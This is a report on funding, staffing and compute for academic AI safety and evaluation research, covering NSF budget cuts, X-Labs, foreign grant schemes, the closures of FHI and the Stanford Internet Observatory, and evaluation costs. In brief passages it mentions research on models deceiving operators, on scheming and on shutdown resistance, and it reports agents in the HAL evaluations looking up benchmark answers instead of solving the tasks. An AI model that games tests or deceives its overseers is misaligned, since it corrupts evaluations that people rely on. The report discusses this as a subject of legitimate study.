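A programme that makes larger awards can make fewer of them. With $30 million, it can make 100 grants of $300,000 or 60 grants of $500,000. In Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026), an NSF spokesperson defends longer and larger awards, saying they reduce paperwork for researchers. In August NSF invited proposals for $1.5 billion of research and encouraged applicants with long-term questions to ask for up to five years of support. A five-year award would suit alignment research because it can pay a doctoral student from start to finish.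 But if total funding stays the same, fewer groups get anything, and small or new groups are likely to lose most.

NSF can commit the whole cost of a grant in the first year or pay in yearly instalments, and the choice affects how many new grants it can make. With $30 million, it can fund 100 three-year grants of $300,000 in full or pay the first instalment on 300 of them. A move towards full payment immediately cuts the number of new grants, but leaves more money free in later years. An analysis in the journal Science, summarised by the news digest Briefly, found that NSF committed about $8.17 billion in 2025, roughly as much as in 2024, but made fewer new grants. Paying more grants in full up front may be part of the reason.

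Timing explains some of the 2026 shortfall. The government shut down for 43 days in late 2025, and the White House then delayed the release of NSF's budget. Some NSF units didn't learn what they could spend until mid-June, which left them about three months of the fiscal year. NSF has until September 2027 to commit its 2026 money, so it could still award some of the missing grants, though it has traditionally committed nearly everything in the first year.

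The most contentious explanation is that officials set money aside for other purposes. Nature reported that the White House withheld $1 billion of NSF's budget for a project called Grand Research Challenges. Mervis (2026), in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*, found that NSF was trimming hundreds of basic science programmes by 20 to 30 per cent or more. His sources suspected that the savings would fund X-Labs, a new programme for independent research organisations. The two reports may describe some of the same money. Republicans on the House Science Committee responded in June that NSF's total funding for the year was in line with earlier years. By early July, however, NSF had committed $2.2 billion, compared with an average of $3.4 billion by that date from 2021 to 2024.

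Congress told NSF not to cut any directorate by more than 5 per cent from its 2024 level. The National Science Board, which oversees NSF, might have asked why programme budgets were falling by more than that, but President Trump dismissed all its members in April 2026 and had not replaced them by late summer. Members of Congress have questioned officials about the missing grants, but they depend on NSF for answers. NSF has declined to explain the cuts to reporters.

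The shortage could become much worse in 2027. NSF's budget request to Congress would cut its computer science directorate from about $0.9 billion to $0.3 billion, and the agency expects the success rate for research proposals across all fields to fall from 18 to 7 per cent. Congress has repeatedly rejected similar cuts. Separately, grant rules that the White House proposed in May 2026 would require political appointees to approve research grants. Researchers seeking a federal grant to evaluate an AI system that a federal agency uses would then need approval from an appointee of the administration that the results might embarrass.

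### Federal money for safe and trustworthy AI

In 2023 NSF opened a programme specifically for safe AI, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. It has since archived the call, so researchers can no longer apply. They can still propose safety work under the general computer science call, where it competes with proposals on topics from algorithms to computing education. The 43 per cent drop in computer science awards is therefore the nearest available measure of what safety researchers face, though awards for safety research could have fallen by more or less.

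In June 2026, NSF and DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, announced AI Forge, a newer programme with a clear focus on safety. It covers interpretability (making a model's behaviour understandable to people), control (keeping that behaviour within verifiable limits) and adversarial robustness (making a model withstand deliberate attack). Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, reports project sizes of $750,000 to $3 million, compared with an average of about $470,000 in the main computer science call. At the launch the agencies were still asking universities for information, so the programme could not make up for the grants missing in 2026.

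AI Forge also differs from an ordinary NSF grant in who picks the research questions. DARPA drew the challenges partly from a January workshop with eight leading AI companies (DARPA, 2026). The programme exists to serve national security, and DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies it by pointing to problems that industry neglects because they have no immediate commercial use. That focus suits research on whether a model can deceive its operators, but a group that wants to audit how companies' chatbots treat teenagers will probably need other funding.

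NSF also supports 29 National AI Research Institutes, each run by several universities. In its latest round, NSF and two companies, Capital One and Intel, put $100 million into five institutes and a community hub, on topics including mental health, materials discovery and drug development. None of the topics is AI safety testing, although the mental health work may overlap with it.

One of the first institutes, AI2ES, lost its renewal in 2025. It was a weather institute, not a safety institute, although its full name includes the words "trustworthy AI". Its researchers worked on AI for weather, climate and coastal oceans, and on forecasts that meteorologists could understand and trust. The University of Oklahoma led the institute, which had received about $20 million over five years for work at seven universities. FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* quotes its director, Amy McGovern,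 as saying the decision "destroys AI2ES". NSF gave no specific reason and said that further awards remained possible. The institute got a year to spend the rest of its grant, which had supported about 50 students at one of its smaller members, Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi. An AI safety centre that relied on a single large award could lose its funding just as suddenly.

### X-Labs and research outside universities

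NSF has announced $1.5 billion over the next decade for X-Labs, its attempt to fund a different kind of organisation. Mervis reports that perhaps half a dozen teams could receive up to $300 million each over six years, so a single X-Lab could receive more than all 600 awards in the main computer science call combined.

NSF first gives a team up to $1.5 million for nine to twelve months to develop its plan. If NSF selects the team for the next phase, it can get up to $50 million a year for two to three years, with a possible extension. NSF pays when the team reaches agreed milestones. A university may host a team during the first phase, but by the second phase the team must control its own spending, hiring, research direction and inventions. A parent institution cannot approve the team's budget or own its patents. An ordinary university laboratory would have to become a separate organisation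 to meet these conditions.

The administration argues that some problems need a full-time team with one goal, which the usual mix of professors, students and short grants cannot supply. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in NSF's announcement that X-Labs would give teams the autonomy and resources to tackle problems that were hard to pursue in conventional laboratories. Adam Russell runs the programme and earlier helped set up CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. In an interview with Ruiz (2026), *A New Model for Science Funding*, he says he wants NSF to fund teams as well as projects, because nobody knows which way of funding science will matter most as AI advances. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) cites as a precedent the brain science institute that the philanthropist Paul Allen funded with $100 million in 2003. Its coordinated team mapped gene expression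 in the mouse brain, which would have been hard to complete with a series of ordinary grants.

Critics object to the source of the money and to the emphasis on technology. Julia Phillips, a former member of NSF's board, told Mervis that discovery research is the basis for any new technology and that the sudden change showed "a total lack of understanding of how science is done". Van Deelen (2026) notes that the 2026 budget contained no money for X-Labs and that NSF officials expanded the programme and brought its launch forward. The Allen institute can't be used to rebut the objection about money, because Allen funded it himself and took nothing from university grants.

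X-Labs will do little for AI evaluation. NSF has chosen five topics, none of them AI safety: scientific instruments, quantum systems, superintelligence for physical systems, biological sequences and the physical limits of computation. The rules also exclude proposals that mainly build testbeds, and technologies that already attract substantial private investment, which would probably rule out a laboratory for testing commercial chatbots. The X-Labs model could otherwise help, because a team that can hire staff and sign contracts in days would avoid the university delays that can make evaluators miss their chance to test a model before its release. In September NSF asked for ideas for further topics, so it could still add AI evaluation, but it would also have to relax those exclusions.

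### Public money in Britain, the EU and Canada

Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a government fund specifically for alignment research, in 2025. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. A single X-Lab could receive more than the entire first round in a year. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers can also receive computing power. The first 60 projects are in eight countries, and the UK government (2026) has promised a second round.

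Part of this money comes from AI companies. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, to the UK government's *Alignment Project*, which also lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among its supporters. A company that pays into a shared fund has less influence over a research group than one that pays the group directly. The size of later rounds may still depend on whether the companies give again, and groups hoping for a second grant will know who contributed to the first.

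A separate British programme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, studies risks that arise when people and institutions use AI widely. UK AISI, a government body, chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications, or under 7 per cent. More than 150 outside reviewers and an expert panel assessed the proposals before the institute made the final choice. Universities competed with businesses and nonprofits for these grants, and the headline figures for both British programmes do not show the universities' share.

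The European Union funds AI research mainly through Horizon Europe, which runs from 2021 to 2027. Much of its money goes to consortia of universities, companies and research institutes from several countries, which apply together under topics that the European Commission sets. The European Research Council, which is part of Horizon Europe, works more like NSF and funds researchers to study subjects they propose. Its five-year grants are normally worth up to €1.5 million for early-career researchers and up to €2.5 million for established ones. One such grant can pay for a small evaluation team for longer than most NSF awards do. Horizon Europe has no single budget for AI safety, and safety projects appear under many headings, so the total for universities is hard to establish.

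Canada set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute helps fund Britain's Alignment Project, so some Canadian money reaches researchers through that scheme. Its budget averages C$10 million a year, which has to cover both its own work and its support for universities.

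## Closed research centres and departing researchers

A university can lose a research group that has plenty of money. The university employs the group's staff, holds its grants and signs its contracts, and the group can do very little if the university no longer wants to do these things. This happened to two well-known groups in 2024, one at Oxford and one at Stanford.

### Oxford and the Future of Humanity Institute

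The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study the largest risks and opportunities facing humanity. A gift from the entrepreneur James Martin covered its first three years. FHI was part of the Faculty of Philosophy but also hired computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. It took on its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Jan Leike, who later ran alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic, spent time there. Owain Evans, another FHI researcher, helped build a test of whether language models answer truthfully, which leading developers still use.

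FHI had little money in its early years and took on some projects to suit its funders, including one on risk models for the reinsurer Amlin. Donors became more generous after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history, and FHI grew to about 40 staff. But FHI never spent a large part of that money, according to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a history by one of its first researchers. The faculty had too few administrators to process new hires, and in 2020 it froze FHI's hiring and fundraising.

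The freeze was relaxed occasionally, but only through negotiation. Routine work was also slow. Staff once needed 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. During the pandemic, an FHI team forecasting the spread of Covid-19 was offered philanthropic money to extend its forecasts to the whole world. The team would have used the money to hire outside software engineers, and the university found such a grant too difficult to accept, so the expansion never happened.

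FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

FHI's critics inside the university thought it behaved badly. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes staff who used Gmail instead of university email and travelled without risk assessments. FHI also bought a guest a SIM card and failed to cancel it, and the faculty had to pay the bill. By then FHI was larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with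 the university. In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996 and apologised for it. The university suspended him while it investigated, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

According to Bostrom, Oxford said it was closing FHI because the university lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. He says that when he asked about the email, officials told him it had played no part. In public, Oxford said only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. The chair of the faculty declined to comment, so almost all the detail comes from people who worked at FHI. Some of them accept part of the blame. Sandberg writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics" to form a stable relationship with the faculty.

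FHI's donor, Open Philanthropy, could not resolve the institute's dispute with Oxford. At FHI's request, it asked the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, but FHI staff told Ough that the request was badly received. Staff also discussed moving to one of Oxford's colleges, transferring to the physics department or leaving the university, but they stayed because they valued the Oxford name. Bostrom now wishes he had closed FHI in 2019 or 2020. GovAI left Oxford and is still operating, which suggests that a team with its own donors may be safer outside a reluctant host than inside it.

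Few research directors are as indifferent to administration as Bostrom was at FHI. But the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional group under the same faculty, also closed, at the end of July 2025. Ough had pointed to it in late 2024 as a group that had survived. Its website gives no reason for the closure, which may have had quite different causes from FHI's. Its philosophers had published on how to design AI agents that do not resist being shut down, and its economists on how to weigh faster growth from AI against the risk of catastrophe. Oxford lost, in under sixteen months, two centres that did such work.

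### Stanford and the Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory, founded in 2019, studied how people abuse social media, including child exploitation and false claims about elections. Its eight staff examined companies' platforms from outside and published what they found, much as AI evaluators do with models. In December 2023 it also reported finding suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators.

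The Observatory's trouble came from its work on elections. In 2020 it and the University of Washington ran the Election Integrity Partnership, in which analysts, many of them undergraduates, logged viral rumours about voting. They sometimes told a platform when a post seemed to break its rules in a significant way. DiResta, the Observatory's former research manager, writes in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026) that the platforms took no action about two-thirds of the time. Republicans in Congress and conservative groups alleged that the researchers were helping the government to censor Americans, which the researchers denied.

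Conservative groups sued the Observatory and its researchers three times, and a House committee subpoenaed Stanford's documents. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reports that the committee also published the names of students, which exposed them to threats. Stanford spent millions of dollars on the defence. The Observatory's director, Alex Stamos, left in November 2023. In June 2024 Stanford let DiResta's contract lapse, and managers told other staff to look for jobs elsewhere.

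The Stanford Internet Observatory denied in a statement that outside pressure had shut it down and said that its founding grants were running out. DiResta, a former staff member, says that Stanford closed it because of the combined effect of lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure. The two accounts overlap, because donors had grown wary. Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (2024) cites a Washington Post finding that the Observatory had struggled to raise money in an increasingly hostile climate. A group that relies on short grants can close because donors hesitate at renewal, even if it never loses a lawsuit.

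The Observatory kept the work that a professor wanted to continue. Jeff Hancock, a communication professor and its former faculty sponsor, took it over and kept the research on child safety, which fitted his own agenda. The rapid tracking of election rumours stopped. The Observatory's journal and annual conference also continued, and the Journal of Online Trust and Safety's *Trust and Safety Research Conference 2026* (2026) announced a fifth meeting for more than 500 people in October. According to The Washington Post's *Stanford's top disinformation research group collapses under pressure*, the last three staff were to leave or find posts in Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, which absorbed what was left of the Observatory. In September 2025 a new Tech Impact and Policy Center with a broader remit replaced that centre. DiResta moved to Georgetown University, and Stamos stayed at Stanford for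 a time as a lecturer.

A federal judge dismissed the last of the suits against the researchers on 1 July 2026, two years after the Observatory lost most of its staff. He found that the plaintiffs could not trace any action against their accounts to the researchers. The case may return. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* reports that the judge first barred the plaintiffs from refiling, then replaced that order, without explanation, with one that allows it.

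Stanford paid for a long legal defence that would have ruined most nonprofit evaluators. But it did not keep the people it had defended, because they were on fixed contracts and it had no obligation to keep them. The University of Washington faced the same accusations, but its group, in which Professor Kate Starbird had led the joint election work, carried on. KUOW's *UW will continue disinformation research* reported the group's plans when the Stanford team shrank, although InvestigateWest's *The University of Washington is trying to weather a storm of setbacks* describes a group hurt by political attacks and the loss of access to platform data. Two cases can't prove that having a permanent professor in charge makes the difference, but they are consistent with what tenure is meant to do.

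AI evaluators could end up in a similar position. A group that measures whether chatbots favour one political party or repeat false claims about vaccines is working on the questions that led to the Stanford subpoenas.

### Centres that opened in 2025 and 2026

Universities have been opening AI centres faster than they close them, and the largest new one was created for independent testing. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). Donors led by Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda gave $30 million, and SUNY added $25 million for research facilities, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). The centre formally opened in November. Spangler (2026) reports in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS,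 Gov. Hochul says* that it will test the most capable AI systems and train safety experts. CBS News adds in *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) that researchers will check whether people can manipulate these systems or use them to compromise privacy.

The state says the centre will bring together more than 80 scientists. Many are probably professors who already work at New York universities, because the gift could not pay for that many new positions. Spread over ten years, the gift provides $3 million a year, enough for about 33 doctoral students at $90,000 each and no professors. SUNY's $25 million is capital funding, which normally pays for buildings and equipment, not salaries. The centre will run its tests on Empire AI, a computing facility shared by New York's research universities, which gives it a resource most academic groups lack. SUNY's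 announcement of the gift does not mention access to models before their release.

The timing also helps. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) notes that new state rules on AI safety and transparency take effect in January 2027, and somebody will have to judge whether companies' disclosures are accurate. Few evaluators are as independent of the AI companies as the centre will be, but it depends on the state government for part of its money and much of its political support, and a future governor could lose interest in it.

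CoRe Safe AI, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, does conceptual research on safety problems that may appear in future systems. Its work is close to FHI's, and Coefficient Giving funded both. Carnegie Mellon is a leading computer science university, where an AI safety group is less unusual than it was among Oxford's philosophers.

Most of the other new centres are broader or smaller. The University of Nebraska (2026) launched an AI institute in February with support from Google and a state research fund. Tufts University received an endowed gift for its institute and hopes to use it to attract donors for five professorships, according to Tufts Now's *A gift to the Tufts Institute for Artificial Intelligence funds university-wide discovery* (2026). Both promise responsible AI, but neither was set up mainly to test models. The University of Cincinnati's centre for trustworthy AI started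 with a federal humanities grant and about $165,000 from its college, according to the university's *UC to launch center focused on ethical AI* (2025). The college's money would pay one postdoctoral researcher for about a year and a half.

The gift to Tufts may prove the most durable of these, although it is far from the largest, because an endowment pays out every year whether or not a donor or politician still cares about the subject. Sandberg draws a similar lesson from FHI, that the length and flexibility of funding matter more than its size. The new centres will also need time to replace those that closed. FHI had been hiring AI safety researchers for about seven years when it received its largest grant, whereas Binghamton began looking for a director in January.

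### Where graduates and professors go

For more than a decade, a growing share of new AI PhDs has gone to companies. According to Stanford's AI Index, about 41 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2011 and about 42 per cent into academia. By 2022 the shares were 71 and 20 per cent. Universities train more AI PhDs than they did in 2011, so the number who stay has fallen by less than the share. Nur Ahmed and colleagues calculated in the journal Science in 2023 that companies were also hiring AI professors from universities at eight times the 2006 rate.

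Pay explains much of this. A new assistant professor of computer science at an American research university typically earns well under $200,000 for the nine-month academic year. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Few AI company jobs pay that much, and not everyone who could get one wants it, but no university salary scale can match that figure. Computing power also draws researchers to companies, since those who want to study the inner workings of the largest models can often do so only at the company that owns them.

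Smaller doctoral intakes are also shrinking the supply of new researchers. The students missing from the autumn 2026 intake would have finished in 2031 or 2032, so evaluation groups and companies will face a shortage of researchers then, even if budgets recover well before.

Some researchers are leaving the United States, though the evidence is mostly about intentions. Three-quarters of the more than 1,600 scientists who answered a poll by the journal Nature in March 2025 said they were considering leaving. Readers chose whether to take part, and unhappy ones had more reason to, so the poll may overstate the share. The European Union has set aside €500 million for 2025 to 2027 to attract researchers from abroad. There is no reliable count of the AI safety researchers who have left, and one who moves to Zurich, for example, can still test the same chatbots.

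Nonprofits attract senior people as well as graduates. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, co-founded Transluce in 2024 with Sarah Schwettmann, a research scientist from MIT. As its head, he can hire engineers at salaries a university department would not approve and have them work on one project for as long as it takes. This leaves him less time for Berkeley, where he was training some of the field's best students.

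Some researchers choose universities over industry. Stephen Casper, who did his doctorate at MIT and led an influential 2024 paper arguing that black-box access is not enough for rigorous audits, has taken an appointment at Harvard, though he could readily have found work at an AI company. Even a few appointments like his matter, because professors choose the next students and decide what they learn to test.

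### Doctoral training and short fellowships

Short safety fellowships have become a common way into the field. MATS, the best known, pairs participants with experienced researchers for about three months and lets some stay longer. Anthropic's own programme, in its recruitment for 2026, offered fellows $3,850 a week for four months and about $15,000 a month of computing power, or roughly $127,000 each. A doctoral student at $90,000 a year for five years costs about $450,000, so a funder could support three or four fellows for the price of one doctorate and have them working on current models within months.

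The results measured so far are encouraging. In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 78 per cent of those who replied were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. Fewer than half replied, and people who had left the field were probably less likely to. One former participant, Marius Hobbhahn, later co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming.

A fellowship does not replace a doctorate. Four months is long enough to run a good experiment that a mentor has already sketched, but rarely long enough to find out that a whole approach to measurement is flawed and build a better one. Doctoral students also learn statistics and experimental design, and they spend years defending their work to people who have no stake in it. Many fellows already have some of that training because they have a computer science degree or are partway through a doctorate. Fellowships turn university-trained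 people into safety researchers quickly, but most fellowships would have fewer good applicants if universities trained fewer people.

Anthropic hires from its own programme, so fellows who want a job there have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Companies can also fund doctorates, usually on less secure terms than a department offers. Mace AI (2026), for example, is funding a doctoral student at the University of Virginia to work on AI safety and ways of evaluating AI agents. The funding covers the 2026–27 academic year, with an option to renew, but the degree will take several years more.

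FHI's Research Scholars Programme, which began in 2018, gave promising young researchers two years at the institute with broad freedom over what they studied. The institute also gave scholarships to Oxford doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. Two years is enough time for a researcher to fail at one project and finish another, which neither a summer programme nor a one-year grant allows. The 2020 hiring freeze stopped FHI from taking on new scholars, and the fellowships that have grown since then are mostly much shorter.

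### Whether departures drain universities or spread their people

FHI is the best evidence for the optimistic view of departures. Its former staff and students now work at AI companies, think-tanks and government agencies, and GovAI has outlived it. Toby Ord, one of its senior researchers, moved to another part of Oxford to work on AI governance, and Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safer AI. FHI had always expected people to move on. Sandberg estimates that it offered only about 30 per cent of them a longer stay when their first contract ended. If the aim is a larger field, a university group contributes by training people who then work elsewhere.

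That argument works for the researchers who have already left, but it leaves out who will train the next ones. A professor who supervises four doctoral students at a time, each for five years, produces about eight PhDs in a decade. A graduate who joins a nonprofit would have left the university anyway, but when the professor leaves and the department cannot refill the post, the field loses the next eight graduates. Closing a centre does the same damage on a larger scale, and the benefits of its staff moving elsewhere hide that damage for some years.

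Where departing researchers go also matters for independent evaluation. A graduate who joins METR or Transluce can still publish findings that embarrass a developer, but one who joins OpenAI is no longer an independent evaluator of its models, even though they may do more for safety there than any outsider could. Most AI graduates go to industry, so for independent evaluation the optimistic view holds for only a minority of departures. On balance, the loss of graduates is tolerable, and in part welcome, as long as universities keep enough professors to train their successors. Losing those professors, or the centres that employ researchers between a doctorate and a permanent post, is much harder to repair, because nonprofits do little doctoral training and companies have no reason to train people who will criticise them.

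## What evaluations cost and who supplies computing power and model credits

Companies charge for their AI models by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word. Groups that test open models, whose weights anyone can download, run them on graphics processors (GPUs) and pay by the hour, unless a shared facility provides the hours free. A university that has kept its professors and students still has to obtain tokens, GPU-hours or both to evaluate models.

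### How tasks, repeats and models multiply

Four numbers determine the cost of a set of tests:

cost = tasks × repeats × models × price per run

A run is one attempt by one model at one task. Suppose a group compares six models on 200 office tasks, such as finding an error in a set of accounts, and each model tries each task five times. That makes 6,000 runs, which would cost $18,000 at $3 a run. A seventh model would add $3,000, and ten attempts per task instead of five would double the original $18,000.

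The price per run depends on the model. In September 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens that Claude Opus 4.1 read and $75 per million that it wrote. A run that reads 150,000 tokens and writes 10,000 therefore costs $3. The same run on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 and $0.40 per million, costs about two cents.

Groups can save money by cutting tasks or repeats, but this makes their results less precise. The standard error is how far a measured success rate typically falls from the true one by chance. With n tasks run once each and a success rate of p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a success rate of 50 per cent, it is 3.5 percentage points on 200 tasks and 7.1 points on 50. The true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so a score of 50 per cent on 50 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 36 to 64 per cent.

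| Tasks | Runs per task | Cost for six models at $3 a run | Standard error at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | $900 | 7.1 points |
| 200 | 1 | $3,600 | 3.5 points |
| 800 | 1 | $14,400 | 1.8 points |
| 200 | 5 | $18,000 | 1.6 to 3.5 points |

The last row has a range because repeats help only if a model's results vary. If a model always passes half the tasks and always fails the others, repeats add no information and the standard error stays at 3.5 points. If it has a 50% chance of passing each task, 1,000 runs are as good as 1,000 separate tasks. A group that only wants an average score should therefore usually add more tasks before running more repeats, though good tasks take skilled people a long time to write.

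Running the same tasks repeatedly shows whether a model is dependable, which an average score doesn't show. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, reports that performance on a test of customer-service agents fell from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when agents had to succeed eight times in a row. An agent with a 60 per cent chance on every task would succeed eight times in a row less than 2 per cent of the time, so these agents must be reliable on some tasks and erratic on others.

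Safety evaluators also look for rare behaviour. If a model deceives its user in one conversation out of 1,000, a group needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the deception at least once. At three cents per short chat, that would cost $90. Agents use tools such as a web browser to work through many steps, and at $3 a run the same search would cost $9,000 per model. A small university group can therefore afford to audit a chatbot's conversations, but searching for rare failures in agents can quickly use up its budget.

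### What published evaluations have cost

Princeton's HAL group has published some of the most detailed accounts of what agent evaluation costs. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Other researchers later added more agents to the leaderboard. By early 2026 it held 242 evaluations that had cost about $46,000 in all, and the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the benchmarks was roughly $800 (*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, 2026).

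Costs vary greatly around the average. Hugging Face collected the figures below, which are for running one agent through a whole benchmark once. Most are for models from 2025 or earlier.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data analysis tasks | $0.19 to $77 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix 50 software faults | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answer questions that need web research | $7.80 to $2,829 |
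| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 machine learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicate 20 AI research papers | About $9,500 |

Newer tests with longer tasks tend to cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, a coding benchmark that includes images, at more than $1,000 for two of three leading models and more than $2,200 for the most expensive. Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better score. On a web-browsing benchmark in HAL, one agent cost $1,577 and succeeded on 40 per cent of tasks, while another cost $171 and succeeded on 42 per cent. The difference came partly from the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and controls what information it receives at each step. A wasteful scaffold adds to the cost of every run.

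Hugging Face concludes that cost now shuts many academic groups out of independent evaluation. That is true of the most demanding designs but less so of a single pass. HAL's single pass cost $40,000, less than half the $90,000 annual cost of a doctoral student used earlier in this report. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000, more than two-thirds of an average award in NSF's main computer science call, and the results would start to go out of date with the next model release. By April 2026, HAL had paused its evaluation of new models to focus on measuring reliability.

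Evaluations also require staff time. Before HAL built common software, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week. Staff also had to check what the agents had done. Kapoor and colleagues used a model to help search the logs of four benchmarks and found agents looking up the answers online instead of solving the tasks. They also found that one scaffold had leaked test data, and they threw out its results after paying for the runs. A tight budget that covers only tokens leaves nobody to make these checks, and the scores would then make the agents look better than they are.

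For tests that ask for a single written answer, researchers can often cut 99 per cent of the computing and keep nearly the same ranking of models. The savings are smaller for agent tests, because each task is a long sequence of steps. Running only the tasks that 30 to 70 per cent of earlier agents passed cuts the cost by a factor of two to three and a half. *EarlyEval* describes a method that predicts an agent's result partway through a run so that the evaluator can stop early. On three benchmarks, the method kept both the rankings and the success rates of individual agents close to the originals. These methods suit buyers who want to know which agent is best. An evaluator looking for a rare and dangerous action can't safely skip the tasks that agents nearly always pass, because a single failure there may be the most important result.

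Sharing results saves money. HAL publishes its logs, and *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) used 58,197 task records from them to study how a buyer with a fixed budget should choose a coding agent. The researchers replayed testing strategies on these records instead of paying for new runs. They also had to recalculate the costs, because inconsistent accounting had distorted comparisons between agents.

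### How NAIRR allocates computing power

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers in the United States access to computing power, data and models. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies, and 28 companies and nonprofits have joined as voluntary contributors. Successful applicants get hours on a university supercomputer, credit with a cloud company, or tokens for a commercial model, but no cash.

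Applicants must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, but only a few of the machines require citizenship. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, describe the steps:

1. The applicant writes a proposal of up to three pages, with a calculation of the GPU-hours or tokens the project needs.
2. At least two reviewers judge it in a monthly round.
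3. A committee matches approved projects to machines or services, and may change the amount. Every supplier has a representative on the committee.
4. Applicants hear the result within three months and then need one to three weeks to get their accounts working.
5. They have 12 months to use the allocation, and they must make their results public.

Start-up projects can use a faster route, which gives them up to three months on a single resource after a two-week review. Neither route is quick enough for most tests of unreleased models, and a group can't easily hold an allocation in reserve because NAIRR asks people to apply only when they are ready to use the resources immediately.

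The matching committee creates a particular problem for independent evaluators, because a company's representative may learn of a planned audit of its model before the audit starts. Applicants can keep their proposals hidden from the companies if they ask only for government-funded machines, but not if they want credits from OpenAI or Anthropic.

NAIRR has been far easier to get than an ordinary grant. By April 2025 it had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects, according to *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025), while about one in five NSF research proposals succeeds. But approved projects don't always get the amount they request. Researchers asked for nearly 100 million GPU-hours in the first year, according to *One Year In* by OpenMined, a nonprofit that supplies NAIRR with privacy software. Early in the pilot, CSET, a policy research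 centre at Georgetown University, estimated that about 3.3 million GPU or node hours were available to projects. Suppliers have since added resources, including one million GPU-hours from the cloud company Voltage Park, and some applicants probably asked for more than they needed, but the gap is too wide for those two things to explain. About 69 per cent of requests came from universities in the top category for research activity, which suggests that the weaker institutions NAIRR was meant to help are applying less.

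NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students had received resources. By September 2026, NSF counted over 800 research projects. These figures do not measure how much computing each project received or what came of it.

### NAIRR's operations centre and its funding

NAIRR began as a temporary programme due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. On 1 September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NSF has awarded the centre $35 million over five years. The centre will build a single website for applications, train and support users, and coordinate the suppliers.

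The award pays for organisation and gives NAIRR no new processors. At $2.50 an hour, the price Hugging Face uses for an H100 (a common AI processor), the whole $35 million would buy 14 million GPU-hours, about a seventh of what researchers requested in the first year. NSF may later expand the centre's duties, depending on its performance and available money, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. A separate NSF programme has about $100 million for some ten state or regional hubs, at most one per state or region.

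The machines have their own funding end dates. Bridges-2 in Pittsburgh, which NAIRR projects share with other users, is funded until 30 September 2027, according to PSC's *Bridges-2*. Companies' contributions are even less certain. NVIDIA pledged $24 million of cloud computing, the largest contribution for which NSF gives a dollar value, but by January 2026 Dahan and colleagues listed its cloud as "On Pause", along with those of Amazon and Google. The companies may have given all they promised, since Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* warns that resources can leave the list once projects have claimed them. Either way, an evaluator who had planned a study around one of those clouds would have needed another supplier.

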